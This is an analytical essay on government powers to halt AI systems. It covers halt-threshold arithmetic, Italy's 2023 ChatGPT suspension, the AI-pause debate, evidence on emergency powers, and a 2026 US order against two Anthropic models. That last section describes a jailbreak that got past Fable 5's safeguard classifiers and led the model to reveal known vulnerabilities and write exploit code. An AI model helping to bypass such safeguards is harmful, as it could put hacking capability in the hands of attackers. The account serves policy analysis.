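Let *H* be 100 and *C* be 10. Let *A* be 30 for a government that has prepared nothing, so its threshold is (30 + 10)/100, or 0.40. Ready enforcement capacity cuts *A* to 2 and the threshold to 0.12.

Now suppose that 100 alarms arrive over some years. Most are weak, a few are strong, and 15 fall in between.

| Number of alarms | Probability that the danger is real | Real dangers expected | Net gain per halt without readiness | Net gain per halt with readiness |
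|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 | 4 | −35 | −7 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 3 | −20 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 20 | 48 |

Without readiness, the official halts only the five systems with strong alarms, for a total net gain of 100. With readiness, the official also halts the 15 in the middle group, and the gain rises to 360.

More than half of that improvement comes from the five halts in strong cases, which the official would have ordered anyway. Readiness saves 28 on each, or 140 in total. The 15 new halts add 120. The sum, 260, is the most the government should pay to build and maintain its enforcement capacity over the period in which the 100 alarms arrive. If inspectors and monitoring cost more than that, readiness loses money even though every decision is sound.

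Of the 20 halts, 14 were false alarms, 12 from the middle group and two from the strong one. None of the 14 was premature, because the evidence at the time justified each halt. The policy was the best one available even though 70 percent of its halts stopped harmless systems. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't show that officials acted too quickly.

Teams that watch computer networks for intruders deliberately accept this kind of record. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) assigns a penalty of 10 to a missed attack and 1 to a false alarm. Its formula differs slightly from the one above because it assigns no penalty to a correct alert. The resulting threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent, so staff who follow it will escalate some alerts that have a nine-in-ten chance of being false.

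### An official who feels only part of the cost

A halt mainly hurts the developer and its users, while the public may blame the official for a disaster. Suppose the official therefore feels only a fifth of *C*, or 2 instead of 10.

Without readiness, the official's threshold is (30 + 2)/100, or 0.32. Only the five strong alarms exceed it, so the official makes the same decisions as an unbiased one and the gain is still 100. With readiness, the threshold drops to 0.04, so all 100 alarms lead to halts. Halting on each of the 80 weak alarms loses 7, and the total is −200.

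This official does more harm than good, despite catching all ten real dangers when the unbiased official catches six. The 80 weak halts are premature, although four of them happen to stop something dangerous. The official was biased all along, but the bias only began to determine decisions when the high activation cost was cut.

The bias needed to do this damage depends on the alarms' probabilities. An official who felt half of *C* would have a threshold of 0.07 and would order the same 20 halts as an unbiased one. The official would start ordering halts on the weak alarms only when feeling less than 30 percent of *C*. If many alarms had a probability of 0.10, a milder bias would be enough.

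Officials can also be biased against halting, perhaps because they are close to the industry. With readiness, an official who treated *C* as 20 would have a threshold of 0.22 and would ignore the middle group. The gain would be 240, less than 360 but more than the 100 the same official would achieve without readiness. Easy activation therefore improves the decisions of reluctant and careful officials, but worsens those of officials who largely ignore the harm to others. A government that expects to have officials of the last kind could keep activation difficult or try to correct their bias.

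### Halts that last longer than planned

The cost of a halt depends on how long it lasts, which the official has to guess in advance. Suppose an unbiased official with ready capacity orders the 20 halts expecting each to cost society 10, but they last longer and cost 30 each. The extra cost is 400, so the gain of 360 becomes a loss of 40. The gain disappears once the average cost reaches 28.

Without readiness, the same mistake would have been slightly less harmful. The official would have ordered five halts, each costing 60 and averting an expected harm of 60, for a net result of zero. But an official with ready capacity who had foreseen the true cost would have set the threshold at 0.32, ordered only the five strong halts and gained 140. The loss comes from underestimating the duration, and ready capacity increases that loss by leading to more halts.

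The example keeps *H* fixed as halts grow longer. A longer halt might avert more harm, for instance by giving safety researchers more time, and this would offset some of the extra cost.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's short halt to ChatGPT gives some evidence about these costs. On 30 March 2023, the president of the Garante, the country's data protection authority, issued an urgent order limiting OpenAI's use of Italian users' data. The order was based on privacy and the protection of children, so the case doesn't help estimate *H* for a catastrophic risk. The activation cost, however, was close to the minimum. The president acted alone under existing European law, and the order would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The board did so on 8 April. Carlo Blengino (2023), a lawyer, objected in an online discussion that the order gave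 no reasons for its extraordinary urgency.

The halt also had a clear way to end. Under the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the regulator would suspend the order once OpenAI had carried out the first seven of nine listed measures, which were due by 30 April. These seven included a notice explaining how OpenAI used personal data, a way for people to object, and a check on users' declared age. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023), access returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

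Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, measured whether the halt reduced programmers' output, one of its possible harms. They compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Austrian, French and Spanish users over the four working days before the halt and the four after it. Across more than 36,000 users, they found no significant overall change in the Italians' output. Less experienced Italian users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing these users down.

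Experienced users closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and tasks attached to a project. This result is weak because it was no longer statistically significant after Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The improvement in less experienced users' accepted changes remained clear after the correction.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's first estimate made the halt look much more harmful. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (April 2023), they reported that Italian users who belonged to an organisation were about 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two working days, then recovered. That version covered about 8,000 users and found no significant change in other measures of output. The later version, which replaced it, used a larger sample and different outcomes. If researchers can reach such different estimates of the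 same halt, an official who has to predict *C* within hours will probably be wrong by a wide margin.

The study also covers only a few days, and programmers could still use other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot. Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's country, jumped on the first working day, and use of hard-to-block connections to the Tor anonymity network rose by about 9 percent over the week. Evasion reduces both the losses a halt causes and the harm it averts. Programmers rely on AI far more than they did in 2023, so a halt of the same length would probably cause greater losses today.

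The same authority's next case lasted much longer. On 30 January 2025, it ordered the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them (Garante, 2025). The order was "definitive" from the start (D'Ottavio, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*) and was still in force in March 2026 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, had told the Garante within days that it was willing to meet, and then made changes to address the authority's concerns. A developer's response can therefore affect how long a halt lasts as much as officials' intentions do, and officials can't be sure of that response when they sign the order.

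### Whether a temporary pause would end

Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher of that surname) fears a much larger error in how long restrictions last. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 percent, meaning legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. Governments might ban it outright, extend a pause meant to be temporary, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build advanced AI.

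Barnett's example of an extended pause is Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The government intended it to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Other moratoriums ended quickly, including the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974. Barnett chose these examples to illustrate the two types, so they show that both outcomes happen but not how often.

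He gives three reasons to expect an AI pause to continue by default:

- Developers may be unable to prove that a new system is safe, particularly if it could hide its intentions.
- People who want a ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, could take up the cause.
- Chips would keep improving during the pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, and governments might hesitate to allow that.

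Barnett also expects a pause to do more harm the longer it lasts, while additional safety research brings smaller benefits. As training became cheaper, more people could break the ban. He thinks a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. People would also wait longer for the wealth and medical advances that AI might bring.

Suppose 18 of the 20 halts in the worked example cost society 10 each, as planned, but the other two become entrenched and cost 200 each. The gain of 360 then becomes a loss of 20, which an official who judges the policy by its typical halt would miss.

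In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger (2023) replied that countries have stopped single technologies for about 50 years without becoming police states. For instance, US regulators made new nuclear plants uneconomical while the rest of the economy kept growing. If he is right, each year of a long pause does less harm than Barnett fears. But the same history supports Barnett's expectation that restrictions can last for decades, and Heninger describes a "regulatory ratchet" that made nuclear rules ever stricter.

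Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Barnett's essay, argued that states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. He also thought that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause would come from outcomes other than an indefinite one. David Manheim, also commenting, wanted strong restrictions to continue until developers could show that their systems were safe, with exceptions for the kinds of AI that experts judged safe. He called it foolhardy to refuse to build a stop button just because the extra time might prove unnecessary, and he doubted that anyone could build one later. Barnett answered that a moratorium normally means not building the technology until the moratorium ends. He and Manheim disagreed partly about words. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts that participants in the wider debate, which included Barnett's essay, could not agree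 on what "pause" meant.

Barnett's argument applies mainly to a general halt on advanced AI. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, and he was sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful systems. An order against one faulty model doesn't require a world government, and the model's developer can often repair the fault. The US suspension of two Anthropic models in 2026, for example, lasted 18 days.

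Stating in advance what would end a halt should make the losses it causes easier to predict, as it did in Italy in 2023. Proposals for larger pauses often don't state such conditions. An essay published by the National University of Singapore criticises an Anthropic report that accepts the need to specify what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who decides, but specifies none of these.

### What the example leaves out

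The example treats each alarm as a separate event, but one halt can affect how people respond to the next. After several false alarms, developers may cooperate less and the public may stop believing warnings. The 15 extra halts gain 120 units but add 12 false alarms, so they would no longer be worthwhile if each false alarm did more than 10 units of damage to the government's credibility. Rivals and activists also have more reason to submit weak complaints once a halt takes only a signature, so officials could face several hundred alarms instead of 100.

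The official in the example must also decide at once, but a real official may be able to wait and learn more. If an alarm has a 0.20 probability of being correct, halting immediately is worth 8 on average. After a conclusive inspection, the official would halt only if the danger was real, which is worth 17.6 on average before counting the inspection. Waiting is therefore better if the inspection and any harm during the delay reduce that value by less than 9.6 in total. Ready capacity can help with this too, because inspectors who are already in place can investigate sooner.

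*Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (2015) models this choice for an official who can announce an outbreak now or keep watching, with a penalty of 1 for each unit of delay. Raising the penalty for a false alarm from 10 to 30 delayed the average announcement from time 6.8 to 9.6 and cut the probability of a false alarm from 21 to 5 percent. An official who feels little of the harm from an unnecessary halt would stop watching too early, even with an accurate view of the danger.

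*H* is the hardest quantity to estimate. If it were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.004 without readiness and 0.0012 with it. Even the weakest alarms in the example would then justify a halt in both cases, so readiness would save money but would not change the decisions of an official who weighed all the costs. Activation cost affects such an official's choices only when it is significant relative to the expected harm.

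People who value the future differently can set *H* at very different levels. Matthew Barnett recounts that Nick Bostrom once concluded that a utilitarian could accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. That reasoning gives enormous weight to people who do not yet exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom instead considers only the interests of people who already exist and would die without new medical technology. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that in many cases the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. Two officials with the same evidence and enforcement capacity could therefore set very different thresholds without either making a calculation error.

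## Are powers used more when they are easier to invoke?

The worked example was based on the assumption that officials order more halts when halts are easier to order. Powers to halt AI are too new to test this, but governments have held other emergency powers for decades, and some are much easier to invoke than others. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have made the most extensive comparison, in their work on states of emergency. A government that declares a state of emergency usually gains power at the expense of parliament and the courts, and citizens temporarily lose some of their rights. About nine in ten national constitutions contain rules for declaring one.

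### How the index works

Bjørnskov and Voigt score constitutions on six features, which they describe in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their 2024 book. The first three determine how hard it is for a government to declare an emergency, and the other three determine what it gains by doing so.

| Feature | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: who can declare an emergency | The legislature or a court | The government or its head |
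| Cost: who must approve it | The legislature or a court | Nobody |
| Cost: which grounds are enough | Only war and natural disasters | "Internal security" or "general danger" |
| Gain: dissolving parliament | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Gain: suspending rights | No rights | All rights |
| Gain: censoring media and taking property | Neither | Both, without due compensation for property |

They convert each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and average each group of three. A high score in the cost group means an emergency is easy to declare. Ghana's 1957 constitution scored 0.14 across all six features. Its 1969 constitution scored 0.51, because it let the head of government declare an emergency, accepted more grounds for declaring one and allowed basic rights to be suspended.

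The index covers only written constitutional rules. It therefore reflects the legal authority needed to invoke a power and part of the burden of justifying its use, but not the staff, equipment and information needed to carry it out.

### Disasters, unrest and the pandemic

Between 1985 and 2014, at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, found that governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters when declaring one was easier, but found no such relationship for political turmoil.

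A government facing a coup attempt may want emergency powers so badly that having to win a parliamentary vote will not deter it. After a flood, it might manage with ordinary law and declare an emergency only if doing so is easy. If this explanation is right, critics of ready enforcement capacity are correct that governments use powers more when they are easier to invoke, at least in less political cases. But difficult procedures would do little to restrain a government with a strong political motive, which is the case these critics fear most.

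The same study found that countries without emergency rules in their constitutions declare emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. This suggests that leaving a power out of the constitution won't stop governments from using something similar. It also seems to support the argument that governments should prepare because they will otherwise improvise, but the countries without these rules usually act under ordinary statutes, so they are not necessarily unprepared. The comparison also rests on descriptive statistics, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

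The political risk of using a power can also change while the written rules stay the same. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied responses to terrorism in 79 countries and found that governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years. They suggest that governments expect emergencies to be unpopular. This supports the view that having to justify a restriction can deter officials even when they already have the legal power to impose it. The deterrent could be weaker for AI, because voters would notice a curfew more than the loss of one model, and some might welcome action against an unpopular company.

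The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a more direct comparison, because almost every government faced the same threat within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) used daily data from 158 countries to examine which governments did so. Across the whole sample, how easily a government could declare an emergency did not predict whether it did, but the powers its executive would gain were a strong predictor.

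Their detailed results are less clear-cut. Ease of invoking emergency powers mattered significantly more in democracies than in autocracies, but its effect among the 95 democracies alone was not statistically significant. The estimates also show that governments were more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose, although Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Governments apparently responded to the danger as well as to the powers available to them.

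Countries that were better prepared for a pandemic declared fewer emergencies. Magnus Lundgren, Mark Klamberg and colleagues found this in a study of 180 countries in the first half of 2020, according to a press release published by the science news service idw. This kind of preparation helps a country cope with a danger, so it is more like the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI than like a kill switch. The study also found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency if others in their region had already done so. If AI halts spread in the same way, one government with a low threshold for halting AI could make halts more likely in other countries.

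### Deaths, rights and lasting effects

Declaring emergencies more often might be worthwhile if it saved lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this with natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, using up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries, each covering one country in one year. They controlled for the number of people affected so that larger disasters would not distort the comparison.

Bjørnskov and Voigt report that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more to gain from an emergency, and that human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. The link with deaths came mainly from constitutions that let governments suspend rights. This is awkward for supporters of ready powers, who expect a government with more powers to protect people better.

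The finding about rights is less certain than the summary suggests. In the detailed results, protection against abuses such as torture worsened most clearly where executives gained more from an emergency, rather than where emergencies were easier to declare.

The results were also much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If easy declarations caused the harm, the harm should be concentrated where governments declared emergencies. Permissive constitutions may instead be a sign of governments that would treat people badly under any rules. Bjørnskov and Voigt checked that disaster-prone countries had not written more permissive constitutions, but this does not rule out a political explanation. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions*, find that how a country produces its constitution has important consequences for its emergency rules.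 The same political conditions could therefore shape both the rules and how governments later behave.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether emergency rules restrain governments. Davenport (1996) found less political repression where the constitution provided for emergencies. Keith and Poe (2004) found more human rights abuses where emergency rules constrained the executive more tightly. Countries with a history of abuse may write stricter rules, which would make strict rules look harmful even if they helped.

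The evidence that emergencies have lasting effects also calls for caution. In their 2024 book *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt report that countries take longer to return to their previous condition when the executive has more power to gain. Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The crises that led to the emergencies may have caused some of that erosion.

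Countries rarely remove emergency rules from their constitutions for good. By 2013, 171 countries had adopted such rules. Only 17 had ever removed them, and all of those except Austria later restored them. This fits the critics' worry that enforcement capacity will long outlast the danger that justified it, although written rules cost almost nothing to keep, while inspectors must be paid every year.

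### When governments break the procedure

A difficult procedure protects people only if governments follow it. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and classified 115 (13 percent) as unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government broke the constitution when declaring it, exceeded its powers during it or extended it past the permitted time. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and governments broke them more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

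Bjørnskov and colleagues also found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. An additional requirement is one more rule a government can break, and a government that expects to lose a vote may avoid holding it. But making emergencies easier to declare did not reliably prevent violations. Among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, violations were more common where the constitution accepted more grounds for an emergency.

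In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were instead substantially more likely in democracies. More permissive emergency rules again increased the risk. People designing an AI power therefore have some reason to define its grounds narrowly, but they can't assume that requiring another approval will restrain a determined government.

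### Tasers and surplus military equipment

Police equipment, unlike a country's constitution, can be assigned at random. In *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) studied police in the City of London for a year. They compared 400 randomly chosen shifts that included an officer with a Taser, an electric-shock weapon, with 400 shifts that did not. Officers with Tasers used force 48 percent more often than officers on the Taser-free shifts, and colleagues who accompanied them without a Taser used force 19 percent more often.

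In 5,981 incidents across the trial, officers drew their Tasers only nine times and fired them twice, according to the University of Cambridge. Barak Ariel, who led the research, thinks that seeing a Taser made suspects more aggressive and that officers then responded with more force, which could include handcuffs or physical restraint. The trial is therefore weak evidence that people use a tool more because it is at hand, but better evidence that a tool can make confrontations worse without anyone using it.

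The Police Federation, which represents officers, objected that the City of London force is small and unusual (PoliticsHome, *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*). The Federation has an interest in the result, but its objection to relying on one force is reasonable.

Studies of military equipment have produced conflicting results. Under the 1033 Program, the US Defense Department gives surplus equipment to local police, who pay only for transport. The Monkey Cage's *Does military equipment lead police officers to be more violent?* (2017) describes one of the first studies, which covered every county in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire. The researchers estimated that if a county went from no equipment to about $2.5 million worth, its police would kill more than twice as many people the following year. To check whether violent areas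 were just requesting more equipment, they also studied police killings of pets, and found that police with more equipment killed more pets too. Lawson found a similar link between equipment and killings of civilians in a larger sample.

Other researchers did not find this effect. *Study finds tactical gear does not cause police to be more aggressive* (2017) reports that a University of Tennessee team concluded the equipment did not make police more aggressive, though the team warned that some of its data were quite limited. The results in *Fatal outcomes of militarization* (2021), in the Journal of Criminal Justice, depended heavily on the data. In the raw data, departments that received more valuable equipment killed slightly fewer people. After cleaning the data, the researchers found that departments receiving more items killed more people, but this link disappeared when they analysed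 departments of different sizes separately.

The transfer records are also unreliable. Kenneth Lowande examined 3.8 million of them and found that more than 15,000 controlled items disappear from police inventories in a typical quarter. He thinks this undermines both the studies that found more police violence and those that found less crime, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues also challenged the finding that the equipment reduces crime, in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*.

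Lowande then made a more reliable comparison, between departments that lost equipment in the Obama administration's 2015 recall and similar departments that did not. He found essentially no difference in crime or officer safety. This counts against the claim that police need the equipment, but it doesn't show whether having it makes them use more force.

Masera (2019), in *Police Safety, Killings by the Police*, estimated that the equipment causes 64 additional police killings a year. He based this on features of the programme that affected which departments received equipment but were unrelated to how those departments behaved. The question remains open, and a 2025–2026 University of Michigan project is investigating whether military weapons increase police shootings.

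### Ready powers that governments left unused

Governments can have a legal power available for decades without using it. The European Union adopted its Temporary Protection Directive in 2001 so that member states could protect large numbers of displaced people without first examining each asylum claim. Activating it requires a proposal from the European Commission and approval by a qualified majority of member governments. They did not activate it in 2015, when more than a million people applied for asylum in the EU, and first did so in March 2022, for people fleeing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Even with the law in place, governments still had to agree to take responsibility for the people it would cover.

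The directive shows that governments don't always use a ready power often. But governments that activate it bear the burden themselves, whereas the burden of an AI halt falls mainly on the developer and its users.

Governments can also turn to a different power when using the first would be politically damaging. States of emergency are extremely unpopular in India and Argentina because earlier governments misused them. Bjørnskov and Voigt think this may explain why neither country declared one during the first wave of Covid-19. India instead imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree without involving parliament, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees. Across their wider sample, democracies whose executives had strong decree powers were less likely to declare an emergency. If the procedure for halting AI is difficult, officials could similarly use an older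 power with fewer safeguards, such as the export-control rules that the Commerce Department probably used against Anthropic.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

Bjørnskov and Voigt studied constitutions because governments can quickly change ordinary laws, so those laws constrain them less. Powers over AI come mainly from ordinary laws and regulations. A legislature that makes it hard to order a halt can relax the procedure in the next crisis, so the restraint may be weaker than in the constitutional studies.

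A government can also gain much more from a state of emergency, which can let it censor the press or dissolve parliament, than from an order against one AI model. During the pandemic, larger potential gains predicted declarations of emergency better than the ease of making them did, so a narrow power to halt a model might be misused less than the constitutional evidence suggests. Anti-dumping law, which governments use against particular foreign exporters, may be a closer comparison for the risk that officials single out one company.

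The constitutional studies give moderate support to the critics' claim that powers are used more when they are easier to invoke, mainly because of the result on natural disasters. An AI malfunction may resemble a natural disaster, since most people would agree that something had gone wrong. A dispute between a government and an AI company is closer to political turmoil, where Bjørnskov and Voigt found that ease of invocation had no effect on use. The pandemic results also support the critics' claim that officials have aims besides safety.

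None of these studies tests whether the additional uses rest on weaker evidence. Bjørnskov and Voigt counted emergency declarations and checked whether they were lawful, which doesn't show whether the danger justified them. An increase in declarations after natural disasters could mean that governments overreact when their powers are easier to invoke, or that governments whose powers are harder to invoke fail to act when they should.

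Supporters of ready capacity can point to decrees and ordinary statutes as evidence that governments improvise when a suitable power is missing or too hard to use. The evidence that improvised powers work worse is much weaker. Davenport's result suggests that they do, but Keith and Poe's finding makes it hard to assume that carefully constrained powers lead to better treatment. The constitutional studies also don't show whether governments would have time after a warning to build the systems needed for an AI halt, such as chip tracking, because a government can declare an emergency without them.

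## The 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to restrict two new Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them everywhere within hours. Statements, letters and testimony from both sides document the decision almost hour by hour. They also show that a government needs little to halt a model that runs on one company's servers.

### From release to withdrawal

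Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

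Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and that they did not object. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government new models up to 30 days early. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

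On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that the caller did not describe.

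The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

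### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

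Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave three commitments by Anthropic as grounds for the withdrawal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

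The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so users still faced a small inconvenience after the halt ended.

Commerce also lifted the controls because it had reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Cyber Security News (2026). But Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane points out.

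### A licence requirement by letter

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but no earlier letter had been nearly as broad as this one.

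Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to restrict foreigners of every nationality, so even a Canadian hospital needed a licence. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert quoted by Reuters in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being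 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said Commerce had never used the interim-control power before.

The 2018 Act also sets out an interagency process with public notice for identifying such technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the US House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it and, if not, what entitled him to bypass it. If the Act did require that process here, some of the order's speed came from skipping a legal step.

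### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export controls apply to exports, and it is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. A user in Paris can send it a question and get an answer, but never receives the model's weights.

US rules also count some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The dispute is therefore largely about whether letting someone use a model "releases" its technology.

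The Harvard Law Review essay considers this a stretch. The bureau has traditionally applied the term to handing over something like source code, the instructions that a programmer writes. It stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein explains that the House thought the bill necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered remote use of software.

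Commerce could reply that access may let foreign developers copy some of what a model can do through distillation, which means training their own models on large numbers of its answers. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. Commerce could instead argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they help people carry out cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answers.

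The order had a firmer basis when applied to foreign employees with direct access to the model weights. But enforcing it against them could have defeated its purpose, because Anthropic might have needed some of them to fix the flaw.

The Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 as a burden on innovation. A year later, the same administration had to adapt a rule about military intelligence instead. This supports the argument that governments without a suitable power will improvise, although the Diffusion Rule was not designed to switch off a hosted service either.

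Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a hosted model is not a release. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have removed the need for a court to decide.

### Two accounts of the motive

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's hacking abilities. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. Officials then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Sacks denied any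 connection with the company's earlier disputes with the government. He argued that a flaw that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, describes a much smaller problem. It says the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that recalling models over such minor flaws would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, but it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a statute with fair procedures.

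Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its own small Haiku 4.5.

This is strong evidence about what Amazon demonstrated, although it comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of the report that she received from Anthropic and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

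But the two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic showed that the jailbreak had not produced anything dangerous, while Sacks was worried about what it might produce. Someone who gets past a safeguard on an easy task may also get past it on a harder one. Anthropic replies that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and that the technique had only unblocked requests of that kind. Testers could check this by trying the technique on increasingly dangerous tasks.

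The accounts also differ on how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access". Anthropic's side emphasises the 90-minute deadline and the lack of details. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials spent the morning asking for a withdrawal before they set the deadline.

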